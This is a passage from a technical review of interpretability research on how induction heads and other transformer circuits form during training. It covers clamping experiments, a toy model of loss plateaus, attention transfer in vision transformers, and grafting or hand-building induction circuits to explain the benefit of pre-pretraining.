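The result for copying was surprising because earlier work had concentrated on how the head finds the right token and often assumed that copying it was easy. The evidence for treating layer 1 as a single unit is weaker. None of the clamps supplies everything except layer 1, so no curve shows whether its two steps would develop smoothly by themselves.

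The subcircuits explain why adding characters or labels to the task delays the sudden drop. When the researchers supplied layer 1 and copying, only extra characters slowed the learning of matching. When they supplied layer 1 and matching, only extra labels slowed the learning of copying. This makes sense because the queries and keys must distinguish more characters, whereas the values and output must keep more labels distinct. Supplying only layer 1 would have hidden this difference, since both changes slow the learning of the remaining steps. The pattern mostly held across five random seeds, although some networks learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

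Singh and colleagues also used clamps to test whether a network needs several induction heads. All eight heads in layer 2 came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Removing head 3, the strongest, from the trained network lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. To find out whether the extra heads had mattered during training, they trained the network again with only one layer-2 head active, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Each head learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full network.

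Head 3 learned fastest in these runs and also formed first in the full network. The order of the other heads changed. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone. When head 3 trained with any one other head, the loss curve came close to that of the full network. The order in which heads form therefore depends partly on which heads are already present, so the order observed in one run is not a fixed property of the heads.

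### A toy model of the plateau

Why should steps that are quick to learn separately take so long together? Singh and colleagues offer a toy model with three vectors, a, b and c, which training must adjust until their combined product matches a target. A version with three ordinary numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose the product abc must reach 1, each factor starts at 0.01, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

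Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training in infinitely small steps, each factor changes in the direction that lowers the loss, at a speed given by the slope. For a, this means

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc

with matching equations for b and c. At the start bc is only 0.0001, so a hardly moves, and b and c hardly move for the same reason. Because the three factors start equal, they stay equal, and each follows dx/dt = x²(1 − x³). While x is small, the solution is close to x = 0.01 / (1 − 0.01t), which stays tiny for most of the run and then shoots up as t approaches 100.

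Clamping c at 1 changes the equation to dx/dt = x(1 − x²). The two free factors then grow exponentially at first and take about ln(100) = 4.6 time units to rise from 0.01. If b is also clamped, a follows da/dt = 1 − a and moves at nearly full speed immediately.

| Free factors | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Until 0.5 | Until 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Two | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
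| One | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

With three free factors, the product covers most of the distance in two time units, after a wait of 98. These figures are only illustrative, because the time units are arbitrary and the waits depend on the starting values. From 0.001, the waits would be roughly 1,000 and 6.9. The model cannot predict the real network's 200,000 and 75,000 iterations.

The three factors grow together and none forms first, yet the loss curve has a long plateau and then a sudden drop. Researchers therefore cannot infer from such a curve that one part could not form until another had.

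*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the process to a few quantities. Muşat and colleagues prove that, for a modified transformer and a minimal task, training changes the weights along only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head, though these need not correspond to the three subcircuits. They also find that the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the input length.

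### Clamping compared with progress measures

Researchers more often study how part of a network develops by computing progress measures at saved checkpoints of an ordinary training run. These measures can involve an intervention. To track copying, Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint a perfect attention pattern and recorded the loss. They compared this with the loss of a network trained with the perfect pattern from the start.

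Both methods showed that copying takes less time to learn than the steps that remain when only step 1 is supplied. But the progress measure showed a sudden drop when copying was learned, whereas the clamped run showed a smooth curve. Copying would seem to have interacting parts of its own if judged by the progress measure alone.

The toy model illustrates the difference. After 90 time units of the run with three free factors, each factor has reached about 0.1. Setting b and c to 1 at that checkpoint gives a loss of ½(1 − 0.1)² = 0.405, while the loss of the intact model is still almost 0.5. The progress measure therefore detects growth that barely changes the ordinary loss. But a grew while b and c were also tiny, and its curve includes the delay they caused. If b and c are clamped at 1 throughout training, a passes 0.1 after about 0.1 time units.

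Singh and colleagues call progress measures correlational for this reason, and regard clamping as the causal method. That is fair if the question is what slows learning down. But a progress measure can show how far copying had developed at a given point in an ordinary run, which a clamped run cannot, because clamping changes how training unfolds. Progress measures are also easier to use on large models whose training data are secret, because they need only the checkpoints. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much computation per iteration, although it may need far fewer iterations.

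### Does an ideal clamp make the task too easy?

A clamp supplies a perfect version of one part of the computation from the first step of training. Real parts are noisy and share the residual stream with the rest of the network. A network might therefore learn quickly under a clamp because the clamp makes its task easier than any real circuit would.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-1 clamp has this effect. In a real network, the identity of a token and the copied identity of the token before it are added together in one vector, and layer 2 has to learn to separate them. The clamp delivers them in separate passes. A sudden drop remained even though this made the task easier, so the evidence that the later steps interact is, if anything, stronger. But because the network no longer had to learn to separate the two identities, the shortening from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations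 probably overstates how much of the delay was due to layer 1. The copying clamp has a similar flaw, because it rules out labels that are not in the input, which an ordinary network has to learn to do before it reaches the plateau.

Singh and colleagues tested the objection for matching by supplying imperfect patterns. They define the strength of an induction head as its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one, so a strength of 0.4 can mean 0.7 on the right label and 0.3 on the wrong one. As they lowered the clamped strength from 1, the curve at first stayed exponential but became slower, which shows that a smooth curve does not require a perfect match. At a strength of 0, the usual plateau and drop returned, and the network solved the task with its other heads.

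In the same experiment, learning was also smooth at a strength of −1, where the head attends only to the wrong label. The network copied both labels from the input and subtracted the wrong one. Because there are only two labels to choose from, a head that always picks the wrong one also identifies the right one. Fast learning under this clamp therefore shows that information about the right label removes most of the difficulty, but not that the network uses this information the way an ordinary induction circuit does.

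Supplying too much of a correct computation can do harm. Singh and colleagues found that forcing one or several layer-1 heads to attend to the previous token made little difference to the speed of learning, but forcing all eight to do so slowed it severely. They suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying, which they cannot do when forced to attend to the previous token.

### Attention taken from trained networks

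Another way to meet the objection is to supply what a trained network computes, including its imperfections. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did this with a one-layer, one-head transformer. Its input was a list of 16 numbers. The first output had to repeat the first number, and each later output had to be the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). During the loss plateau, the network got the first output right and tended to repeat the same token in the remaining places.

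Gopalani and Hu took the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run, froze them and trained the remaining layers from random weights. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they instead froze the trained MLP or only the trained embeddings. These controls show that a part from the finished run does not remove the plateau merely because it is trained.

The comparison is not quite even, though, because the frozen attention layer came with the embeddings it had been trained with, while the frozen MLP was paired with a new attention layer. That new layer would have to learn to produce outputs in the same directions as the old one. Part of the MLP's failure to help may therefore come from the kind of lost co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found in image networks.

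A milder intervention avoids this difficulty. Gopalani and Hu trained the whole network but multiplied its attention to the correct positions by a constant. The network still had to learn its own attention, so its learning speed did not depend on receiving a perfect pattern. Multiplying by 10 from the start made learning faster, and multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made it much slower. These opposite effects make it likely that attention limited learning on this task.

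Factual knowledge might seem a less promising case, since MLPs are thought to store much of it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding weights on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The wording of the biographies varied, and the researchers tested the model's knowledge of each person with sentences it had not seen about that person.

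The model first learned how common each city or company was. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach using only these frequencies and no information about individuals. It learned who worked where only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people. One statistical explanation is that the model may need several examples of each person before it can detect that the attributes belong to individuals.

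Zucchet and colleagues tested another explanation with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model, saved checkpoints, and restarted training from the same initial weights, replacing the new model's attention patterns with those a checkpoint computed for the same text. When the checkpoint came from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. If the plateau had come only from the need to train on each person repeatedly, better attention would not have removed it.

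They propose that the model learns slowly until its attention connects each attribute to the person's name. Once that connection forms, the correction for a wrongly predicted employer can reach the positions where the name is stored. Without it, the correction spreads over irrelevant words. In the reference model, attention from the attributes to the names did grow during the plateau.

More training does not always make a part more useful to supply. Models learned less well with attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with patterns from the untrained model. At those steps, the reference model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and hardly to the name. This helps with learning general frequencies but interferes with learning about individuals.

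The supplied patterns depend on the text, so the new model receives the reference model's analysis of each sentence as well as a general rule about where to attend. The new model also has the same starting weights as the reference model. This should matter less when supplying attention patterns than when transplanting weights, but each pattern goes to a head whose other weights started at the same values as the donor head's. Repeating the experiment with a reference model trained from another seed would test whether the shared start contributes to the result.

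### Attention transfer in image models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the benefit of pretraining these models comes from attention. Their main donor had learned to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs. They trained a recipient, starting from random weights, to classify the photographs, replacing its attention patterns at every layer with the donor's patterns for the same image.

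The recipient reached an accuracy of 85.1 per cent. Training without a donor gave 83.0 per cent, and continuing to train the complete donor gave 85.7. The recovery share, measured on accuracy, is therefore 78 per cent. As a control, Li and colleagues supplied the attention patterns of an untrained network. This reduced accuracy to 72.7 per cent, which shows that the benefit comes from what the donor learned.

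It also depends on the donor's training data. The table compares donors pretrained on different images, including COCO (a smaller set of everyday scenes), and recipients tested on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals).

| Donor's pretraining data | Task | No donor | Attention only | All weights | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 78% |
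| ImageNet-22K | ImageNet | 83.0% | 84.4% | 85.5% | 56% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 83.0% | 83.1% | 85.2% | 5% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 75.9% | 74% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 79.9% | 48% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 83.8% | 66% |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention transfer works less well when the donor's images differ from those of the new task. The size of the drop appears to vary widely, judging by the recovery shares. Attention from the COCO donor was almost useless, while attention from the ImageNet donor recovered nearly as much on iNaturalist 2017 as on ImageNet itself.

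A version of the objection about ideal clamps applies here too. The donor's patterns contain about 10 million numbers for each image, so they could reveal much of what the image shows. A recipient might get the answer from them instead of learning useful features of its own. Li and colleagues found that the recipient's internal representations resembled the fully trained donor's no more than an independent network's did, so the recipient had not simply rebuilt the donor.

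They also tried a version in which the recipient computes its own attention and is trained to imitate the donor's. It still reached 85.7 per cent, and this is a stronger reply because the network needs no donor when it is tested. A further control would supply the donor's attention patterns for a different image, which would keep general habits, such as attending to nearby patches, but remove information about the current image.

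Other donors do not work as well. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 donors from 11 families of models. Seven families helped a standard recipient, and the other four harmed it by up to 5.1 percentage points compared with training without a donor. Longer training did not change this in the families Qin and colleagues followed for 100 passes through the data.

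All four harmful families contain components that the standard recipient lacks, such as an extra normalisation step or a trainable scaling of each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the recipient, with untrained weights, all four became helpful. Adding the components alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, so they did not cause the gain.

The standard recipients may never have received good attention patterns, so it would be wrong to conclude that such patterns harmed them. In one method, Qin and colleagues copied and froze the donor's attention weights, but the same weights can produce different patterns when the layer's input is different. In the other, the recipient had to learn to imitate the donor's patterns, and it failed to do so in its last three layers.

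### A supplied part that helps only at one stage

Most of the experiments so far supply a part that already serves the behaviour being studied. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) instead supplied a part from a network that had learned to solve the task in another way. They again used two-layer transformers and Omniglot characters, but gave each of 12,800 characters a permanent label, so the network could either look up the label in the input or remember it.

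The network first looked up labels with an induction circuit. It later switched to a mixed strategy, in which it memorised each character's usual label and selected that label from the input, regardless of which character the label was next to. The researchers call the relation between the two strategies "coopetition", a blend of cooperation and competition.

To test the cooperative side, they trained a new network on inputs whose labels constantly changed, so that it could succeed only by looking them up. Starting from random weights, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it a frozen second layer and output matrix from the end of the earlier run, even though the donor network had by then abandoned looking up. But the donor had used an induction circuit earlier in training, so its second layer might have kept something from that period.

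Singh and colleagues therefore trained another donor on inputs that only the mixed strategy could solve. Its second layer also enabled the recipient to learn to look labels up, but only if they took the layer from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Before that, the layer had probably not learned enough, and afterwards it had become too specialised. If they had transplanted the layer only from the finished donor, the result would have suggested that the two strategies had nothing useful in common.

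They extended the toy model to cover both strategies. Looking up now requires the product abc, and the mixed strategy requires dbc, so b and c stand for the shared second layer. With asterisks marking the target values, the loss is

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

where the double bars measure the size of a difference. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, because the first layer cannot fully serve both strategies. The constant μ makes the mixed strategy better in the long run. Since d has more entries than a, it takes longer to learn. In simulations, a grows first and then shrinks as d replaces it, much as looking up appears and disappears in the real network.

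A model with several adjustable constants can easily fit one curve, so its predictions are a better test. If μ is zero, looking up should persist, because it is faster to learn and no worse in the end. Singh and colleagues tried to make μ zero by using the same picture for the relevant character in the input and the character to be labelled, instead of two drawings of the same character. This makes matching easier for an induction circuit and gives the mixed strategy no advantage. Looking up then persisted to the end of training in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

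## Grafting an induction circuit into a fresh language model

A graft supplies part of a network only once, as starting weights, while a clamp has to stay in place throughout training. Fittschen and colleagues used grafts to find out why a language model learns English faster after brief training on other data. They conclude that most of the early benefit comes from an induction circuit that persists after the switch to English.

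Researchers call this short period pre-pretraining, and they often use artificial data for it. A simpler explanation for its benefit is that any training may leave the weights in a state that is generally easier to train from. Earlier experiments that transferred only the attention layers or only the MLPs did not rule this out, because those parts are too large to be identified with a single computation.

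### Two stages with a reset in between

All the models are 12-layer transformers with 127 million weights. In stage A, a donor trains on one of five kinds of material:

- English web text
- German web text
- Turkish web text
- English text with every word replaced by its part of speech, so that "the cat sleeps" becomes "determiner, noun, verb"
- Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language with 64 types of bracket, in which every bracket must eventually close but different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]"

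After stage A, Fittschen and colleagues replace the donor's embeddings and output matrix with new random ones. They also train a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the vocabulary changes even for a donor trained on English. Only the 12 layers can therefore carry over what the donor learned. In stage B, these layers train on English text that does not overlap with the stage-A text. The baseline skips stage A and starts stage B with random weights throughout. Three seeds set the starting weights, the order of the text and the tokenizer in each condition.

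After 10 million words of stage B, the best English donor gave a perplexity 45 per cent below the baseline's. The best German and Turkish donors reduced it by 35 and 37 per cent, so knowledge of English accounts for little of the benefit. Parts of speech reduced it by 20 per cent and Shuffle-Dyck by 11 per cent. The researchers tuned the stage-B learning rates for the baseline, so these figures, if anything, understate the gains.

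### The advantage and the baseline's own induction heads

The English donor's advantage is largest while the baseline has no induction heads. In a stage-B run of 100 million words, it peaked at about 30 per cent, then shrank as the baseline formed its own heads, between about 15 million and 30 million words. By the end it was about 4 per cent. The part-of-speech donor's advantage followed the same course, peaking at about 17 per cent and disappearing by the end.

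The Shuffle-Dyck donor had no induction circuit after stage A and formed induction heads no earlier than the baseline. Its advantage peaked at about 15 per cent after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads, so pre-pretraining can evidently help in more than one way. An advantage of about 5 per cent persisted to the end.

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether stage B reuses the donor's heads or builds new ones by training the same donor layers three times, with different seeds for everything else. They then counted how many of the 144 positions had an induction head.

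| Starting layers | Positions with an induction head in any run | Positions with one in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 0 |
| Shuffle-Dyck donor | 19 | 0 |
| Part-of-speech donor | 5 | 4 |
| English donor | 4 | 3 |

The donor had formed the heads common to all three runs in stage A. The random layers also started out identical in the three runs, yet heads formed in different places in them each time, so the starting weights do not determine where heads form. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar inheritance in models deepened during training by copying layers. Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished model are further-trained copies of early ones.

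This evidence is still correlational. The donor's heads survive, but its advantage could come from something else in the same layers that the baseline happens to learn at about the same time.

### Grafting and re-drawing the same parts

For the interventions, Fittschen and colleagues used the English donor trained on 100 million words. They copied groups of its parts into an otherwise random model and, separately, re-drew the same groups at random in the donor. The table shows the recovery shares after 30 million words of stage B.

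| Heads | Grafted alone | Grafted together with layer 0 (the first layer) | Re-drawn alone | Re-drawn together with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (the baseline) | 14% | 100% (the full donor) | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads | 31% | 64% | 87% | 28% |
| Four induction heads | 19% | 39% | 71% | 14% |
| All six circuit heads | 15% | 79% | 59% | 6% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 37% | 97% | 28% |

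Grafting layer 0 and the six circuit heads recovered 79 per cent of the donor's gain, and re-drawing them left only 6 per cent. Neither result would be enough alone, because a successful graft does not rule out an equally good source of the advantage elsewhere in the donor, and a damaging re-draw could mean that the group is only one of several things the advantage requires.

The effects of layer 0 and the six heads are not additive. Layer 0 alone recovered 14 per cent and the six heads alone recovered 15 per cent, but together they recovered 79 per cent, more than the sum of 29. Re-drawing layer 0 removed 70 per cent of the gain and re-drawing the six heads removed 41 per cent, but re-drawing both removed 94 per cent, less than the sum of 111.

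*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why this happens when researchers overwrite activations, and the same logic applies to grafting. Suppose an output requires both A and B. Restoring only one of them in a network that lacks both has no effect, so each looks useless. Removing either one from an intact network destroys the output, so each looks responsible for all of it. When parts depend on each other in this way, adding up their individual effects underestimates their combined effect in tests of sufficiency and overestimates it in tests of necessity.

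Training complicates this reasoning because a recipient can learn a missing part. With layer 0 in place, the previous-token heads added 50 percentage points and the induction heads 25, but together they added only 65. A recipient that already has previous-token heads probably forms its own induction heads early enough to gain part of the benefit of grafting them. Relearning may also explain why the donor lost only 13 per cent when the researchers re-drew its previous-token heads, even though these were the most useful heads to graft. Alternatively, other heads in the donor may have already performed part of the same function. Tracking the attention scores of the re-drawn heads through stage B would help distinguish between these explanations.

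Small differences in the table are weak evidence. The three baseline runs in the researchers' next experiment ended with perplexities from 86.0 to 92.4, a range of more than a third of the donor's lead, so the gap between 15 and 19 per cent could easily be chance. The gap between the circuit heads (79 per cent) and the random heads (37 per cent) is about 7 points of perplexity, while the full donor's three runs were within 1 point of each other.

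### What the first layer supplies

A previous-token head has to attend one position back whatever the tokens are, so it needs queries and keys that are nearly the same at every position. But early in the network, the residual stream mostly holds information about the particular token. The donor's layer-0 MLP solves this by adding the same vector at every position, which later heads can use to build their queries and keys. Fittschen and colleagues found this by changing parts of layer 0 in the trained donor and testing the model on repeated random tokens.

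| Change to the donor | Attention of a previous-token head to the previous token | Attention of an induction head to the right token | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| Layer-0 MLP output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| Layer-0 MLP output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Layer-0 attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

The average retains only the constant, which was enough to keep both heads working. Most of the copying survived too, since guessing equally among 16,000 tokens would give a loss of 9.7. Layer-0 attention has a different role. Several of its heads copy the current token, and that copy determines what the induction head searches for.

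This explains why grafting without layer 0 gives poor results. The grafted previous-token heads read the constant from a direction where the recipient's random first layer does not write it. Training must then either supply a constant or adapt the heads to what is already there.

### Building the circuit by hand

Grafted weights may carry some knowledge of language along with the circuit. Fittschen and colleagues therefore wrote a circuit directly into a random model without copying any of the donor's weights. They used only the positions of the donor's heads and some statistics measured by running it on random tokens. They kept the typical size of random weights, so the result differs from an ordinary random model in structure but not scale.

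Three heads in layer 0, the **self heads**, attend from each position to itself. Their queries and keys come from two similar random matrices, so a token's query matches its own key better than it matches other tokens' keys. The heads copy the token's identity into a fixed set of 64 directions in the residual stream, called the current-token code.

**The constant from the first MLP.** In this architecture, each of the MLP's 2,688 neurons has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector, d. For a residual-stream vector x, the MLP adds

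MLP(x) = Σ SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

where the sum runs over all neurons. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g and u point in similar directions, the neuron is active mainly when both products are positive, so its average activation is positive. If they point in opposite directions, the average is negative.

In the donor, d leans towards one shared direction in neurons of the first kind and away from it in neurons of the second kind. A neuron with an average of +0.2 and a lean of +0.07 contributes +0.014 along that direction, as does a neuron with an average of −0.2 and a lean of −0.07. Thousands of these small contributions add up instead of mostly cancelling. When the researchers gave the random neurons the same pattern, the constant was 0.50 times as long as the MLP's output, compared with 0.38 times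 in the donor. The pattern also appears in the German, Turkish and part-of-speech donors.

**Previous-token heads.** The model represents position with rotary embeddings. These divide each query and key of 64 numbers into 32 pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If queries and keys are the same everywhere, the score for a token Δ positions back is

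score(Δ) = Σ A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

where θ_p is the speed of pair p, A_p its strength and φ_p an angle that the head's weights determine. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. Setting φ_p equal to θ_p makes every term largest at Δ = 1, the previous token. The researchers did this for the eight fastest pairs and used the 12 slowest, which hardly turn over short distances, to subtract a nearly fixed amount. The following table works this out for fast pairs of strength 1.

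| Positions back | Fastest pair alone | Eight fast pairs | After the slow pairs' subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 6.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 6.93 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 4.35 | −2.58 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −6.97 |

The fastest pair alone would confuse one position back with seven, because it turns almost full circle between them. Using pairs with different speeds removes the ambiguity. The subtraction matters because the constant is stronger at some positions than at others, and the whole score scales with it. If the constant were equally strong everywhere, the subtraction would make no difference, since attention depends only on differences between scores. But if it were 20 per cent stronger two positions back, the fast pairs would give that token 8.31, more than the 8.00 for the previous token. After the subtraction, the token two back scores zero even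 with the stronger constant, and a stronger constant only pushes more distant tokens further below zero. Without the slow pairs, one donor head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.75.

Fast and slow pairs have similar roles in much larger models. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that previous-token heads in Gemma 7B (about 7 billion weights) rely on the fastest pairs. They argue that content-matching heads use the slow ones. *Chimera* (2026) found that a previous-token head in Qwen3-4B (4 billion weights) has one fast pair that fixes the distance and strong slow pairs that add a flat background. The design is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small donor, though neither study transplanted anything.

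**Induction heads.** Each previous-token head writes the earlier token's identity into a second set of 64 directions, the previous-token code. Four induction heads compare the current-token code at their own position with the previous-token code at earlier positions. They use the slow pairs because a match should count equally at any distance. Before any training, they put between 0.74 and 0.81 of their attention on the right token. They then write that token's identity into a third set of directions, which the new output matrix has to learn to turn into a prediction.

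After 30 million words of stage B, the median perplexity over three seeds was 88.4 for the baseline, 70.9 for the full donor and 70.5 for the hand-built circuit. The recovery share is

(88.4 − 70.5) / (88.4 − 70.9) = 17.9 / 17.5 = 102%

The extra 2 per cent is 0.4 in perplexity, which is within the variation between seeds, so the two did equally well.

The graft recovered 79 per cent. The other 21 points may be missing because the grafted heads had developed alongside particular neighbours and fitted less well among random ones. The shortfall need not reflect some further ability in the rest of the donor, since a hand-built circuit closed the gap without those other parts. The hand-built circuit also avoids a problem that Singh and colleagues found with trained layers, which can fit a recipient unusually well if both started from the same random weights.

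### Circuit or convenient starting point

The hand-built circuit is the study's best evidence against the idea that pre-pretraining merely leaves weights that are easier to train. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) also found evidence against this idea. Giving a transformer random weights with the same average and spread as a pretrained model's, layer by layer, did not reproduce the benefits of pretraining.

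But weights can have helpful structure without containing a particular circuit. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, noticed that in trained image transformers the product of the query and key matrices resembles the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output matrices resembles its negative. Initializing models this way raised ImageNet accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. The hand-built circuit also makes queries match keys and attention heads copy tokens, so some of its benefit might come from these general properties.

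A deliberately broken circuit would be a good control. The experimenter could make the previous-token heads attend two positions back, or have the induction heads read the wrong code, while changing nothing else. If the broken circuit recovered almost nothing, the gain would have to come from the working connection. The six random heads serve as an informative control for the graft. The graft contains 9.7 million weights, 7.7 per cent of the model, but about 8.5 million of them belong to layer 0, which both versions share. The heads that account for the difference between 79 and 37 per cent hold about 1.2 million weights, just under 1 per cent of the model.

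### Faster learning or earlier copying

The experiment tested the claim that a model learns English sooner because it already has an induction circuit. This could mean that the circuit helps the model learn other things, as a finished layer 1 helped Singh and colleagues' networks learn matching and copying. It could also mean only that the circuit starts predicting repeated text earlier in training. Either effect would lower perplexity, the only outcome Fittschen and colleagues measured.

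The timing suggests that the second reading explains most of the effect. If the circuit had greatly sped up the learning of grammar or vocabulary, more of the lead would probably have remained after the baseline formed its own induction heads. Measuring the loss separately on tokens that continue an earlier sequence and on all other tokens would test this directly. A lower loss than the baseline's on the other tokens would be evidence that the circuit helps with learning beyond copying.

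Lower perplexity also does not imply that a model has become better at learning from examples in its input. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short sequences of repeated random tokens into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion weights, keeping the amount of computation the same. The sequences reliably increased the activity of induction heads but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with a few worked examples. On one group of these tasks, the largest model did best when trained without them. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most harm to models trained only on natural text, which suggests that a model can have active induction heads without depending on them much.

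Training also continued to update the grafted parts. The heads stayed in the same positions, which suggests that the model kept using them during stage B, but only a run with the circuit frozen could show whether the circuit helps in its original form.

### How long the advantage lasts

The grafts and the hand-built circuit were tested at only one budget, 30 million words. The table shows how the full donors' advantage changes with the amount of English in stage B. Both donors trained on 100 million words in stage A. Each row uses its own tokenizers, so perplexities are comparable only within a row.

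| Words in stage B | Baseline | English donor | Shuffle-Dyck donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 656.2 | 441.9 (33% lower) | 688.1 (5% higher) |
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 (45% lower) | 242.6 (3% lower) |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 (21% lower) | 82.9 (8% lower) |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 (3% lower) | 44.9 (4% lower) |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 (1% lower) | 32.2 (3% lower) |

At 300 million words, the English donor's lead is within the variation between seeds. Even at 100 million words, a recovery share would mean little, because the lead is 1.3 and the baseline's standard deviation is 0.6. The graft therefore gives the model early what the baseline soon learns anyway, and there is no sign that it improves the model in the long run.

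How soon the baseline catches up should depend on when its own induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for this. If B is the number of sequences in a training batch and C their length in tokens, the heads begin to form after about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

Fittschen and colleagues used batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts that the heads form after about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. That is towards the end of the period in which their baseline formed its heads, although the formula comes from models with a different tokenizer. Model size made no significant difference to the timing. Doubling the batch size should delay the heads by about 55 per cent in tokens, so a grafted circuit's advantage should last roughly 55 per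 cent longer, which would be easy to test.

A permanent change to the architecture may have more lasting effects. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each head mix the keys and values of neighbouring tokens, so a single layer can perform induction. They report faster learning or better performance in models with up to 19 billion weights. Like smeared keys, however, the change could help with any computation that involves neighbouring tokens, and it remains available throughout training.

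Pre-pretraining can also do harm. Donors trained on only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish made perplexity 24 to 51 per cent worse than the baseline after 10 million and 30 million words of stage B, and still 6 to 13 per cent worse after 100 million. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) calls a similar effect "ossification". In that paper, small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with much more new data. But ossification is supposed to result from too much earlier training, and these donors had very little.

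Fittschen and colleagues do not determine the cause. The learning rate may have contributed, since the best rate for 1 million words of English was four times the rate for 100 million. The part-of-speech donor with 1 million words trained at a much lower rate and was never more than 6 per cent worse than the baseline. Whatever the cause, a graft from a poorly trained donor could fail for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

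At 300 million words, the Shuffle-Dyck donor had overtaken the English donor, and it did better with every seed. This result depends on a single donor, because those trained on less Shuffle-Dyck finished close to the baseline, but that donor was also the best of the Shuffle-Dyck donors at 30 million and 100 million words. Its advantage did not come from an induction circuit, and grafting experiments have not yet identified the source. Studies disagree about how long such gains last. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found none left after 1 billion tokens, while *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) still found better benchmark scores after 100 billion.

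## Transferring only the attention layers or only the MLP layers

Grafting an induction circuit requires finding its heads first. A coarser method, which avoids this search, is to copy all of a donor's attention layers, or all of its MLPs, into a recipient. The experimenter starts the rest of the recipient from random weights and trains the whole network. If copying the attention layers speeds up learning and copying the MLPs does not, whatever was useful in the donor is probably in its attention layers. The donors in these studies have usually been trained only on artificial data, so knowledge of words or facts can't explain the benefit.

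### Pre-pretraining on artificial data

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on artificial data for 500 to 4,000 steps, carried over the weights and then trained on web text for a fixed number of steps. The experiments varied only the artificial data and the length of the first phase. The table shows some of the data types used in this paper and in later research.

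| Data | Example | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | Close the most recently opened bracket first |
| Crossing brackets (Shuffle-Dyck) | ( [ { ] ) } | Close every bracket, in any order |
| Copying | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Repeat the input |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | Repeat the input without repeated tokens |
| Stack | 1 2 3 pop → 2 1 | Track a pile of tokens and list what is left, from the top |
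| Cellular automaton | a row of 0s and 1s → the next row | Apply a fixed rule to neighbouring cells |

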